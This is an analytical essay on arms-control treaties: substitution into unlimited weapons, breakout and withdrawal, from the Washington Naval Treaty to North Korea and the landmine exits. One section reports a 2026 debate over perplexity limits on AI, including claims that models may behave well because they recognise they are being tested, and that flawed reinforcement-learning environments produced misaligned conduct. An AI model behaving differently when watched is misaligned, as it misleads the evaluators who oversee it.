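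Even a limit that takes effect immediately rarely surprises countries, because they can see that negotiations are under way. France, for example, announced its final nuclear tests more than a year before the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature.

Negotiators can also base limits on what countries did before the talks began. Suppose a treaty will limit each country's yearly drone production to 60 percent of what it makes in the year of signing. If Norland builds 50 extra drones that year, its limit rises by 30 drones in every later year. The extra drones would not raise its limit if the treaty used an earlier year. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 used 1986 as the base year for its first limits. But the protocol's 2016 Kigali Amendment, which limits the refrigerants known as HFCs, bases developing countries' limits partly on their consumption in 2020–22 or 2024–26. A country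 could therefore get a higher limit by using more HFCs in those years.

Backdating has its own drawbacks. A country that has only just begun to develop an industry gets a low limit, while one whose production has collapsed since the baseline year gets a generous one, as Russia did under the Kyoto Protocol. Backdating also does little about knowledge, because a treaty can make Norland scrap its extra drones but can't erase what scientists learned from a nuclear test.

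A third remedy is an interim freeze, in which countries hold back while they negotiate or ratify. The Threshold Test Ban was still unratified on 31 March 1976 because the two governments had not agreed on rules for peaceful nuclear explosions. The White House announced that it expected neither side to test above 150 kilotons in the meantime and that it had no immediate plans to do so. The treaty did not formally take effect until 1990.

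Announcing a freeze in advance can itself cause a rush. Eisenhower's 1958 suspension of nuclear testing was an interim freeze, and the laboratories had ten weeks to prepare for it. Starting a freeze on the day of the offer would avoid this, but the country making the offer would have to stop before knowing whether its rival would too.

Countries may also have less reason to race for insurance before a treaty takes effect if it leaves them a way to act later. The United States had not tested a nuclear weapon since 1992 and did not resume before the comprehensive test ban. Clinton instead supported research to maintain the weapons without testing, and reserved the right to withdraw if the government could no longer vouch for an essential weapon. This kind of exit makes it safer to give up testing, but other parties then have to plan for a possible withdrawal.

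## Moving competition into what the rules leave free

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans all nuclear explosions, but most agreements are much narrower. Countries can then keep competing through substitution, which means moving money and talent into whatever an agreement doesn't restrict.

Substitution differs from cheating because every step may be legal. Under a 10,000-ton limit on cruisers, a navy cheats if it builds a 13,000-ton ship and reports it as 10,000 tons. If it instead builds twenty cruisers of exactly 10,000 tons, it has obeyed the limit, and there is no violation for inspectors to catch or other parties to punish. Companies do this too, for instance by designing chips that fall just under the thresholds in export rules.

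### When substitution defeats an agreement

Norland spends 100 a year on missiles until a treaty limits it to 40, which frees 60. It moves a share *s* of the freed money into drones, which the treaty does not mention. Each unit of spending on drones does *h* times as much harm as a unit spent on missiles. The total harm, which was 100, is now

40 + 60*sh*.

The treaty reduces harm if *sh* is less than 1.

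| Share moved to drones (*s*) | Relative harm of drones (*h*) | Total harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 40 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 52 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 70 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 100 |
| 0.9 | 1.5 | 121 |

The share depends mostly on how well drones can do the work of missiles. Substitution defeats the treaty if drones are a close substitute and at least as dangerous. If they are a close substitute but fairly harmless, the treaty still achieves most of its purpose, even though Norland spends as much on weapons as before.

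The Montreal Protocol relied on manufacturers replacing the banned chemicals with substitutes that did little or no damage to the ozone layer. Some of these substitutes, the HFCs, are strong greenhouse gases, so *h* was close to zero for the ozone layer but not for the climate.

A limit can also reduce an activity that it leaves free. If Norland uses its drones mainly to find targets for its missiles, it will want fewer drones once it has fewer missiles. Economists call such goods complements. In this case, *s* is negative in the formula, and the treaty leads to larger cuts than its text requires.

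### From battleships to cruisers

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were heading for an expensive race in battleships. On 6 February 1922 they signed a treaty in Washington with France and Italy that limited the total tonnage of each country's capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers). *The Washington Naval Treaty* (Somogyi and Blanton, 2022) gives the ratio as 5:5:3 for the United States, Britain and Japan. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons, and the five countries agreed to build almost none for ten years.

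Cruisers are smaller than battleships and larger than destroyers. The treaty limited each one to 10,000 tons but set no limit on how many a country could build. Hoffman, a Marine Corps major who taught history at the United States Naval Academy, writes that the failure to cover smaller warships led at once to an arms race in them. A navy that built 7,000-ton cruisers risked meeting an enemy's 10,000-ton ones, so all three of the largest navies soon built cruisers at or near the maximum. Japan exceeded the limit and understated the size of its new cruisers by as much as 3,000 tons.

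According to Ramold's *London Naval Treaty* (2022), the Washington limits had left Japan with fewer battleships than its rivals, so its navy wanted many heavily armed cruisers to support them in a fleet battle. By 1927 Japan had 214,000 tons of modern cruisers in service or under construction, compared with 155,000 for the United States.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the battleship race moved into cruisers. Under the treaty the United States gave up 771,000 tons of capital ships, Britain 591,000 and Japan 415,000, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Naval Treaties* (2012). Japan's modern cruisers of 1927 equaled about half the tonnage it had given up, and America's about a fifth. Both navies would have built some cruisers anyway, so these shares overstate the shift, though they also omit destroyers and submarines, which would raise them. Much of the capital-ship tonnage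 was obsolete or unfinished, so the navies lost less by giving it up than the totals suggest.

Arms Control Wonk seems to overstate the case when it calls the ten-year pause in battleship building a "fiction" because competition moved to heavy cruisers and submarines. Japan completed no new battleships during the pause, which the parties later extended to almost 15 years, and a 10,000-ton cruiser could not do the work of a ship three times its size.

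The money saved is harder to estimate. American naval spending fell to one-sixth of its 1918 level and stayed near there until 1934, but 1918 was a war year. Congress had also rejected a large building programme in 1919 and cut the naval budget further in 1920, before any treaty existed. From 1923 to 1932, Congress authorised fewer ships than the treaties allowed. Hoffman concludes that the American and British navies would have been no bigger without limits, and that the agreements mainly restrained Japan.

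If that is right, the treaty saved American taxpayers less money than the 771,000 tons of cancelled and scrapped ships suggest, and the United States lost its lead in cruisers because Congress would not pay for them. Henry Stimson, who led the American delegation to the London naval conference of 1930, made the same argument in his memoirs, blaming Congress, the president and public opinion for the ships the country did not build.

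### From battleships to aircraft carriers

The treaty also limited aircraft carriers, but the navies had hardly any in 1922, so they had plenty of room to build more. Each country could also convert into carriers the hulls of two capital ships that it would otherwise have scrapped. These conversions could reach 33,000 tons each, compared with 27,000 for other carriers. The United States turned two unfinished battlecruisers into the *Lexington* and the *Saratoga*, and Japan produced the *Akagi* and the *Kaga* the same way.

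The navies' own requests show what they would have preferred, which makes it unusually clear that the limits caused this shift. In the 1920s the American navy's senior board ranked the modernisation of battleships first and new carriers last. From 1934, as the end of the limits approached, the navy asked for more battleships than carriers every year. Hoffman finds similar priorities in Britain and Japan, and writes that the carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga* existed only because of the treaty.

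Carriers turned out to be far more useful than battleships in the Second World War. In the formula, *h* was well above 1, although almost nobody knew it in 1922. By limiting battleships, the weapon admirals valued most, negotiators pushed three navies into gaining experience with carriers. Hoffman thinks no country gained a relative advantage from this, but an agreement meant to slow naval competition probably sped up the development of carriers.

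### Closing the gap in London

The parties tried to limit smaller warships at Geneva in 1927 and failed. One difficulty was that they used cruisers differently. The United States wanted a few heavily armed ships to scout for its battle fleet and escort it, while Britain wanted many lighter ones to police its empire. At London in 1930, negotiators solved this by dividing cruisers into two classes. Heavy cruisers had guns of more than six inches in calibre, and light cruisers had smaller guns. The tonnage limits were as follows:

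| | United States | Britain | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy cruisers | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 |
| Light cruisers | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 |
| Destroyers | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 |
| Submarines | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 |

The treaty also limited individual destroyers to 1,850 tons, so that a country could not build a cruiser and call it a destroyer.

The London treaty's two cruiser limits for Japan totaled about 209,000 tons, slightly less than the modern cruisers Japan already had or was building in 1927. The limits for the United States totaled about 324,000 tons, more than twice what it had or was building that year. The treaty therefore held Japan roughly where it was and left the United States room to catch up. In 1930 and 1931, Japanese naval building fell to its lowest level since the war, although the liberal government of the time also wanted to save money.

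In December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice that it would withdraw from all the naval limits. It had begun designing battleships of about 72,000 tons that year, but did not start building the first, the *Yamato*, until 1937, when the limits no longer applied. The ship was therefore legal, though people often cite it as an example of cheating.

Hall (1982), in *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936*, concludes that the breakdown of naval limitation showed the weakness of a system that was "neither geographically nor technically comprehensive". The technical gaps explain the cruiser race of the 1920s, but they explain Japan's exit less well, because Japan left after the London treaty had closed most of them. Japan resented its lower ratio and had invaded Manchuria in 1931. Closing the gaps may even have made leaving more attractive, since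 a country that can compete legally in cruisers has less need to leave a treaty on battleships.

### Nuclear tests move underground

The 1963 test ban still allowed underground tests, because the governments could not agree on inspections. For most purposes, underground tests were a close substitute for the tests it banned. In April 1964 an American intelligence committee found that neither geology, nor cost, nor the need for measurements would stop a new nuclear country from testing underground. The National Security Archive (2013), a research group at George Washington University, published the committee's report.

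From 1964 to 1970 the United States averaged more than 40 tests a year, all of them underground, compared with 32 in 1957 and 96 in 1962. If the treaty was meant to stop countries from developing new weapons, it did little to stop those that already had nuclear weapons.

The Partial Test Ban Treaty did much more to reduce fallout, the radioactive material that explosions scatter through the air. The average radiation dose from fallout worldwide peaked in 1963 and has since fallen by more than 90 percent. France kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980, so the decline would have been faster if they had joined.

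Underground tests sometimes leaked. In December 1970 an American test called Baneberry sent a radioactive cloud 8,000 feet into the air, and some particles reached Canada. Soviet tests leaked more regularly. In 1971 a State Department official told a British diplomat that Washington could have raised six Soviet incidents from the past year. The treaty forbade any explosion that spread radioactive debris beyond the testing country's borders, so some of these leaks were probably violations. The two governments seldom discussed them in public, because neither wanted to encourage opposition to testing.

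Moving nuclear tests underground seems to have had a drawback that the fallout figures don't measure. Public anger about fallout had helped bring about the 1963 treaty, and underground testing removed much of the reason for that anger. Governments did not seriously pursue a complete ban again until Jimmy Carter became president in 1977. The Pentagon's opposition might have prevented a ban anyway, but the public put less pressure on governments to stop tests it could no longer see and no longer feared.

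### More warheads on each missile

SALT I, the interim agreement of May 1972, froze American and Soviet missile launchers for five years but did not limit how many warheads each missile could carry. The United States had 1,054 launchers for land-based missiles.

Until 1970, every American land-based missile carried either one warhead or several aimed at the same target. The new Minuteman III carried three warheads that could each hit a different target. By 1975 the United States had put this missile in 550 of its launchers. The other 504 held older missiles that could attack one target each, so the force could attack 2,154 targets instead of 1,054 without adding launchers. The Soviet Union first tested missiles of this kind in 1973, and its largest eventually carried ten warheads.

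Multiple warheads may also be more dangerous than the extra launchers they replace. Suppose Norland and Sudland each have 1,000 missiles in underground silos, and destroying one silo takes two warheads. If each missile has one warhead, Norland would have to fire all its missiles to destroy half of Sudland's. If each has ten, Norland could destroy all of Sudland's missiles with 200 of its own and have 800 left. Each government then has more reason to strike first in a crisis and more reason to fear that the other will.

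By the but-for test, however, the launcher freeze explains little about why either country wanted multiple warheads. The United States had already put the first Minuteman III missiles into service in 1970, and submarine missiles with even more warheads followed in 1971. It had developed both partly to overwhelm Soviet missile defences, which a separate treaty signed the same day as SALT I strictly limited. At most, the freeze made multiple warheads more attractive, because a government that wanted a larger arsenal could no longer dig more silos.

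The freeze arguably mattered more once missiles could carry several warheads. If it kept the Soviet Union from building 100 more silos, for example, it prevented 100 warheads when each missile carried one, but as many as 1,000 when each carried ten. SALT II, which the two countries signed in 1979 but never ratified, limited the number of warheads on each type of missile, much as the London treaty had extended the naval limits to smaller ships.

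### Limiting how well AI models predict text

In November 2026 two leading American AI companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, began a public argument about whether a proposed limit on AI would cause substitution. On 30 November OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that keeping people in control requires limits on how capable AI becomes relative to humans. Eight days earlier, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, their chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed a way to measure such limits.

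Companies train their most capable language models in two main stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection. In reinforcement learning, the developer rewards the model for doing tasks well, such as solving problems or writing code. Perplexity measures the result of pretraining. If a model assigns the correct next pieces of a test text the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on up to *p*ₙ, then

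log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)/*n*.

A model that always gave the correct piece a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2 and a log-perplexity of about 0.69. Lower numbers mean better predictions. Researchers also call log-perplexity the pretraining loss.

Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that they will not cross until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. He puts GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, at about 0.99 and GPT-4 at about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began producing important results in mathematics, and he expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68.

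Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own figures, but he pointed out that pretraining loss takes no account of reinforcement learning. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on the reply, gives his figures for four OpenAI models. The scores come from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests of ability:

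| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet also had nearly the same loss, even though their scores rose from 130 to 140.

Kaplan expects a limit on pretraining alone to push companies further into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents. In the formula, Kaplan thinks *s* is large and *h* is above 1.

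The evidence for a large *s* is stronger than the evidence for a high *h*. The scores in the table show directly how far models can improve while their loss stays the same. On danger, Kaplan's figures show that Anthropic's larger recent models did somewhat better on automated tests for misaligned behaviour (conduct that conflicts with what their developers intend). But he warns that models have also become better at recognising tests, so the better scores may partly reflect models behaving well because they recognise that they are being tested.

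Kaplan also argues that companies could game the measure at almost no cost, by changing how they train a model so that its loss looks worse without the model being weaker. This would be closer to misreporting a cruiser's tonnage than to building a different ship, although it might not break any written rule. Even if all companies are honest, their losses are hard to compare because each company uses its own test text. OpenAI's figures, for example, come from predicting its own computer code.

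Pachocki conceded that perplexity misses progress made after pretraining. He argues for using it anyway partly because he thinks pretraining creates a model's abilities and later training draws them out. If so, the two stages are partly complements, and a limit on pretraining would eventually restrict what companies could get from later training. The rise from GPT-4o to o3 shows that a base model with a loss of 0.90 had a lot left to draw out, but not how much would be left after several more years of reinforcement learning on the same base.

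Companies also have strong reasons to invest in reinforcement learning even without a perplexity limit. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from work done after pretraining. A perplexity limit would therefore have restrained OpenAI very little in those years. It would also be responsible only for any investment in reinforcement learning that companies added because of it.

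A limit of 0.70 on log-perplexity would restrain a company much more now. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one. Some of the acceleration may be a quirk of the measurement, as the philosopher Toby Ord suspects. But if it is real, companies that stopped at 0.70 would lose a lot of progress, and reinforcement learning might not make up for it.

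Kaplan would track more than pretraining loss, including the abilities of finished models, their capacity to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Testing finished models would capture progress from either stage of training, so a company could not escape the limit by shifting effort from one to the other. But developers can test only for abilities they have thought of, and Pachocki favours perplexity partly because he expects the next important abilities to be ones nobody is testing for yet.

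## The advantage of being first to break or leave an agreement

A country that cannot get what it wants within an agreement can break it or leave it. The first to do so may gain a lead because the others are still observing its limits. The value of this breakout depends on the response window, the time the others have to detect it and respond before the lead becomes decisive.

### Schelling on rearmament

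The economist Thomas Schelling thought this danger would be severe in a world that had given up nuclear weapons, because a treaty can remove the weapons but not the ability to make them. He compared this to Switzerland, which he said doesn't really have an army but could have one tomorrow if it decided to today. In *A world without nuclear weapons?*, Schelling (2009) pointed out that the United States took about five years to build its first two bombs, while India, which already knows how, might need only a few weeks. He doubted that inspectors could find every hidden supply of plutonium, since enough for a bomb would fit in the freezing compartment of his refrigerator.

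In a serious crisis, each government would suspect the others of rearming and would start to rearm too. The first to finish could attack its rivals' nuclear facilities or demand access to dismantle them. Schelling therefore expected former nuclear powers to keep "hair-trigger mobilization plans" and to regard every crisis as a nuclear one.

This race can start even if neither government is aggressive. Suppose Norland earns 3 if neither country rearms, 2 if it rearms alone and 1 if both do, but loses 10 if only Sudland rearms. Norland likes mutual restraint best. If it thinks Sudland is rearming with probability *r*, it expects 3 − 13*r* from holding back and 2 − *r* from rearming. It will rearm if *r* is above 1/12, or about 8 percent, and suspicion can easily reach that level in a crisis.

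Isegoria's *The worst military confrontation is one in which each side thinks it* (2026) reprints passages from Schelling's 1966 book *Arms and Influence* that compare such a crisis to the summer of 1914. European armies then depended on railways to get troops to the border first, and preparing for war looked the same as starting one. The comparison may be weaker than it sounds, because Gavin (2026) argues in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* that Schelling and others often based their ideas about surprise attack and arms racing on a simplistic reading of history. Nobody has observed a race between disarmed nuclear powers, so the argument rests mostly on its logic.

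### Twenty hidden missiles

Part of that logic is arithmetic. Suppose a treaty limits Norland and Sudland to the same number of missiles, and Norland secretly keeps 20 extra. Each missile carries one warhead, and Norland needs two to destroy one of Sudland's missiles on the ground. If Norland fires everything it has, Sudland is left with the following:

| Limit for each country | Sudland's surviving missiles if Norland is honest | If Norland has hidden 20 |
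|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 500 | 490 |
| 100 | 50 | 40 |
| 20 | 10 | 0 |

When the limit is 1,000, the hidden missiles make no practical difference, because 490 missiles are as frightening as 500. When it is 20, they remove Sudland's ability to retaliate. When it is zero, Norland has the only 20 missiles in the world. The danger therefore begins before complete disarmament, when the limit falls to the number of missiles a country could hide. Inspectors who might overlook 20 missiles are good enough to verify a limit of 1,000 but not a limit of 20.

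Missile defences would raise that threshold. If Norland could also shoot down 40 missiles, its hidden stock would already be enough to protect it at a limit of 100. *Stability at Low Nuclear Numbers* (Reppy and Kelleher, 2017) reports a similar warning from George Lewis. He expects the balance between the largest nuclear powers to become unstable below about 500 weapons each unless governments can cap the spread of such defences.

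But the table assumes that Norland knows where all of Sudland's missiles are. If Sudland keeps its last 20 on submarines that Norland can't find, those 20 will survive no matter how many missiles Norland has hidden. Small arsenals can therefore be fairly safe, and the problem becomes hardest to avoid when countries give up the last weapons that could survive an attack. Schelling himself thought drastic reductions made sense. By Reppy and Kelleher's figures, the world total fell from more than 64,000 weapons in 1986 to about 8,900 in 2016, not counting those awaiting dismantlement, but stayed far above the numbers in the bottom row.

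### Would the lead be decisive?

Breaking out of an agreement benefits a party only if it gains a lead quickly, the lead is useful, and it lasts long enough that rivals can't respond in time. Whether a breakout would meet each of these conditions is open to dispute.

How quickly a country could rearm depends on what disarmament leaves behind. In *Freezer Burn, Part II*, a reply to Schelling, Bollfrass (2009) argues that only the United States and Russia could conceivably hide enough material to stay close to a weapon. Other countries would have to make new plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which takes longer and requires plants that inspectors can watch. Schelling's estimate of a few weeks therefore seems plausible for a country with a secret stock of material and a team that has stayed in practice, but not for every former nuclear power.

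Bollfrass also doubts that a handful of weapons would be much use. He argues that nuclear weapons are good at destroying cities, but that wars end when armies lose. There is some historical support for his view. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, yet the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in 1948. Schelling counted about eight wars in which only one side had nuclear weapons, including Argentina's war with Britain and an Arab-Israeli war. Nobody used the weapons in any of these wars, which Schelling attributed to a powerful taboo.

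These cases suggest that a nuclear monopoly gives a country less power to coerce others than Schelling's argument requires. They are less reassuring about a race to rearm, because in most of them the nuclear power was not fighting for survival and did not expect its enemy to have nuclear weapons within weeks. A government that did face these dangers might use its first few bombs on the enemy's laboratories, which would preserve its lead even if the attack did nothing to defeat the enemy's army. Schelling noted that ordinary explosives or saboteurs might also destroy the laboratories, so a country could try to win the race without any nuclear weapons.

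In *Shared responsibilities for nuclear disarmament*, Sagan (2009) argues that the ability to rearm can deter countries from breaking a disarmament agreement as well as tempt them to, because a country that rushes to rearm knows that others may do the same. He also expects the major powers to punish small violations more firmly in a disarmed world, because they could no longer rely on their own arsenals to deter the violator. Michael Quinlan, a British defence official, thought it imprudent to count on such "worldwide and long-sighted wisdom". Sagan replied that a world with many nuclear powers needs that wisdom even more.

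Bollfrass adds that the great powers would never have disarmed unless their relations had improved and they had agreed on a way to enforce the treaty with conventional forces. Those conditions would probably be met when the treaty was signed, but it would also have to last if relations later worsened, as they did between Japan and the other naval powers after 1922.

### The Soviet resumption of 1961

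The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958, after rushing to finish tests that autumn, and negotiated in Geneva over a permanent ban. They had no treaty and no inspections. Schelling (2005), in *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, first published in 1960, nonetheless considered the pause genuine arms control. Each side held back partly because it expected that if it resumed testing, the other would too.

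The Soviet Union announced at the end of August 1961 that it would resume nuclear testing. It set off the first device on 1 September and carried out more than 50 tests in about two months. The largest, on 30 October, is still the most powerful nuclear explosion in history. Its yield was about 50 megatons, roughly a thousand times the combined yield of all 37 American tests in the autumn of 1958.

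The Soviet laboratories could not have organised such a series within days of the announcement. The physicist Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the largest bomb, recalled in his memoirs that Khrushchev told the weapons scientists on 10 July that tests would resume that autumn. Sakharov objected, and Khrushchev publicly rebuked him. Soviet diplomats were still negotiating at the time. But the July decision does not show that the Soviet Union had always planned to use the pause as cover. By then the two sides were in a crisis over West Berlin, and *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) reports that Khrushchev's military was pressing him to resume.

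Whether the Soviet Union broke a promise is also debatable. Eisenhower had announced at the end of 1959 that the United States considered itself free to resume testing but would give notice first. The Soviet government had said it would not test unless the Western powers did, and France, an American ally, exploded its first device in February 1960. But France had never joined the pause, and the American and British governments had kept to it.

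President Kennedy responded with underground tests in mid-September but did not resume testing in the atmosphere until 25 April 1962, almost eight months after the Soviet Union did. He delayed partly because he worried about world opinion and hoped for a treaty, and partly because the United States had to prepare a large test series in the Pacific. In March 1962 he told Americans that he had learned from the secret Soviet preparations never again to offer a moratorium without inspections.

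The Soviet Union therefore gained a lead, but not a decisive one, because the United States still had several times as many nuclear warheads. Eight months of extra testing mattered little against an arsenal that could already destroy the Soviet Union, just as twenty hidden missiles matter little against a thousand. The same head start might have been far more dangerous between two countries with no nuclear weapons.

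Both sides then made up for much of the testing they had put off. Burr and Montford count more than 200 weapons tests by the two superpowers in 1961 and 1962.

### Whether staying ready deters a breakout

American officials concluded that they should have been better prepared. When Kennedy sought Senate approval for the 1963 treaty banning all but underground tests, the Joint Chiefs of Staff set conditions for their support. One was that the United States stay ready to resume atmospheric testing promptly if the Soviet Union broke the treaty. The government kept facilities for this purpose on Johnston Island in the Pacific into the 1970s.

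The Soviet Union never resumed atmospheric tests after the 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty. American readiness to resume its own tests may have helped, but the treaty let both countries keep testing underground, so neither had much reason to break it. The case is therefore only weak evidence that readiness deters countries from breaking an agreement.

In theory, readiness can work either way. Suppose Norland and Sudland have both disarmed, and each would notice the other's rearmament after three weeks and start its own at once. If Norland moves first, the results depend on how many weeks each needs:

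| Norland needs | Sudland needs | Time for Sudland to act before Norland has weapons | Time in which only Norland has weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 weeks | 26 weeks | 23 weeks | 3 weeks |
| 26 weeks | 8 weeks | 23 weeks | none |
| 8 weeks | 8 weeks | 5 weeks | 3 weeks |
| 2 weeks | 2 weeks | none | 3 weeks |

If only Sudland prepares, it can overtake Norland even when Norland moves first, so Norland gains nothing by doing so. But the same preparations would give Sudland a 21-week monopoly if it moved first. Norland cannot be sure that Sudland is preparing only to respond, so it prepares as well. Once both can rearm in eight weeks, the first to move again gets a three-week monopoly, as when both were slow. But if Norland moves first, Sudland now has five weeks instead of 23 for threats, talks or a conventional attack before Norland has weapons. If both can rearm in two weeks, Norland has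 its weapons before Sudland notices.

Faster detection doesn't have this drawback. If each country noticed a breakout after one week instead of three, the monopoly in the last two rows would shrink to one week without either country getting better at breaking out. Readiness is also safer if an enemy can't destroy it in a first attack. Schelling thought the superpowers had made the Cold War less dangerous by moving from exposed bombers to dispersed and hidden missiles, because a government whose weapons will survive can safely wait. The equivalent in a disarmed world would be many scattered laboratories, which are harder to bomb but also harder to inspect.

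Schelling also suggested that in a crisis where both sides had begun to rearm, they might agree to build small arsenals together, supervised by the inspectors who had been verifying their disarmament. This would give up the treaty's main goal but remove the advantage of rearming first.

### Why treaties let countries leave

A country that wants to escape a limit may be able to leave the agreement instead of breaking it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) surveys eight treaties and treaty systems. They commonly set out how a single country can leave, but none sets out conditions that would end the whole agreement. If a treaty has no terms for leaving, the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties generally allows a country to leave only if all the parties consent, if they meant to allow it, or if the nature of the treaty implies it. An unforeseen change of circumstances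 justifies leaving only under narrow conditions.

An exit clause can persuade countries to join an agreement they would refuse if it bound them for good. Suppose Norland thinks a treaty has an 80 percent chance of going well, which would be worth 5, and a 20 percent chance of meeting a new danger, such as an outsider building the banned weapon. If Norland could not leave, it would lose 30 in the second case. On average the treaty is worth 4 − 6, or −2, so Norland refuses. If it could leave after six months and lose only 5, the treaty would be worth 4 − 1, or 3, and Norland would sign. Barbara Koremenos and Allison Nau, whose 2010 study Finke cites, discuss withdrawal terms as an incentive of this kind. Finke adds that a government with no acceptable way out is more likely to cheat.

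A notice period gives the other parties time to respond. If they need six months to prepare and the treaty requires three months' notice, they may be three months behind when the departing party is free to act. Longer notice closes the gap but makes joining riskier. The treaty is worth signing for Norland as long as Norland would lose less than 20 before it could leave. According to Finke, a four-month notice period would be shorter than most of those in the 86 agreements that Koremenos and Nau analysed.

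A notice period helps only if the country leaving the agreement complies until the period ends. A country that has secretly done most of the work before giving notice may need only days to finish once the agreement no longer binds it. The other parties must also be willing to act, which was the main difficulty with North Korea.

### North Korea leaves the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 lets most of its parties use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes but forbids them to build nuclear weapons. A party may leave with three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests, and it must tell the United Nations Security Council what those events are.

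North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. When inspectors arrived in 1992, they found that its account of its plutonium did not match their samples. It gave notice of withdrawal in March 1993, then suspended the withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect. Under a 1994 deal with the United States, it froze its plutonium production in exchange for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors. That deal collapsed after American officials accused North Korea in 2002 of secretly enriching uranium. On 10 January 2003, North Korea announced that it would be out of the treaty the next day, arguing that it had already served all but one day of its notice ten years earlier. It tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006.

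The evidence that North Korea gained the technology for its bomb by joining the treaty is weak, though people often describe the case that way. It had begun building the reactor that produced its plutonium several years before it joined, and the Soviet power reactors it hoped to get in return for joining never arrived. Membership did make its programme look more legitimate for several years, and the threat to leave gave it something to bargain with.

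North Korea had also broken its promises before it left the treaty. Sagan notes that it had secretly removed nuclear material from its Yongbyon reactor complex in the 1990s and started its enrichment programme with help from Pakistan. Governments have never settled whether its withdrawal was valid, so counts of the treaty's parties still differ by one.

The breakout was not especially fast either. More than three and a half years passed between the announcement and the first test, which gave other countries ample time to respond. They tried talks and diplomatic pressure, but an attack would have exposed Seoul to North Korean artillery. Koch and colleagues argue that Kim Jong-Il believed the survival of his regime was at stake, while the governments opposing him had less to lose. This case counts against Bollfrass's hope for a swift conventional response, though Sagan could reply that the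 United States tolerated a small North Korean arsenal partly because the US arsenal was very large.

Sagan proposes to make such exits less rewarding. The Security Council could declare in advance that it would treat withdrawal by a country already caught cheating as a threat to international peace. Suppliers could sell sensitive nuclear equipment only to buyers that agree, if they withdraw, to keep accepting inspections, shut the plant and return the equipment. Under these rules, a country could still leave the treaty but could not keep its benefits. The rules would have had less effect on North Korea's reactor, which the country built itself.

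No other country left the treaty in the two decades after North Korea withdrew in 2003, though many people had feared that its neighbours would. Japan and South Korea had the technical ability to build weapons and a new reason to want them, but both also had an American promise of protection, which made a bomb of their own less urgent.

### Russia's neighbours leave the landmine convention

Five countries left the 1997 convention banning anti-personnel mines within two months of each other. All five border Russia, although Lithuania and Poland border only its Kaliningrad territory. Russia never joined the convention. In March 2025, three years after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving. Finland announced its own plan two weeks later. After their parliaments approved, the five countries gave the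 required six months' notice. The withdrawals of the three Baltic states took effect on 27 December 2025, Finland's on 10 January 2026 and Poland's on 20 February 2026.

These countries left the convention to match their neighbour Russia, not to get ahead of it. Russia was outside the convention, had never given up the mines and was using them in Ukraine. Finland had destroyed about a million mines to comply, and it now has to replace whatever it wants to use. For a country next to a hostile outsider, one disadvantage of a treaty is the time it would need to rebuild what it has scrapped.

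The convention's exit clause probably gave them a reason to hurry. If a country is at war when its six-month notice period ends, its withdrawal does not take effect until the war is over. The drafters wanted to keep governments from abandoning the ban just when they were most tempted to use mines. But this means a government that fears an invasion has to give notice at least six months before one might begin. Ukraine was already at war when it decided to leave, so it could not withdraw until the war ended. In July 2025 it told the United Nations that it was suspending the convention instead, although the text makes no provision for this.

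It is hard to tell whether one exit prompted the others. Four of the governments acted together, which suggests that they were responding to Russia and not to one another. Finland's military leaders had also raised the question of leaving months before its neighbours' announcement. Still, acting as a group may have made leaving easier, because critics could not single out one country. Lithuania's withdrawal from the convention on cluster munitions, which took effect in March 2025, had already shown that a European democracy could leave such a treaty. Norway, which also borders Russia, decided to stay in the landmine convention.

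## When export controls speed up independent development

A country cannot withdraw from another country's export controls as it can from a treaty. If those controls cut it off from a technology, it has to smuggle the technology in, find another seller or build its own. The controls make building more attractive because they raise the price of whatever still gets through and show that foreign supply could stop at any time.

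### Buying or building

Norland buys computer chips from Sudland for 10 a year. It could make equally good chips for 8 a year, but it would first have to spend 40 on factories. Sudland's policy affects which is cheaper over ten years:

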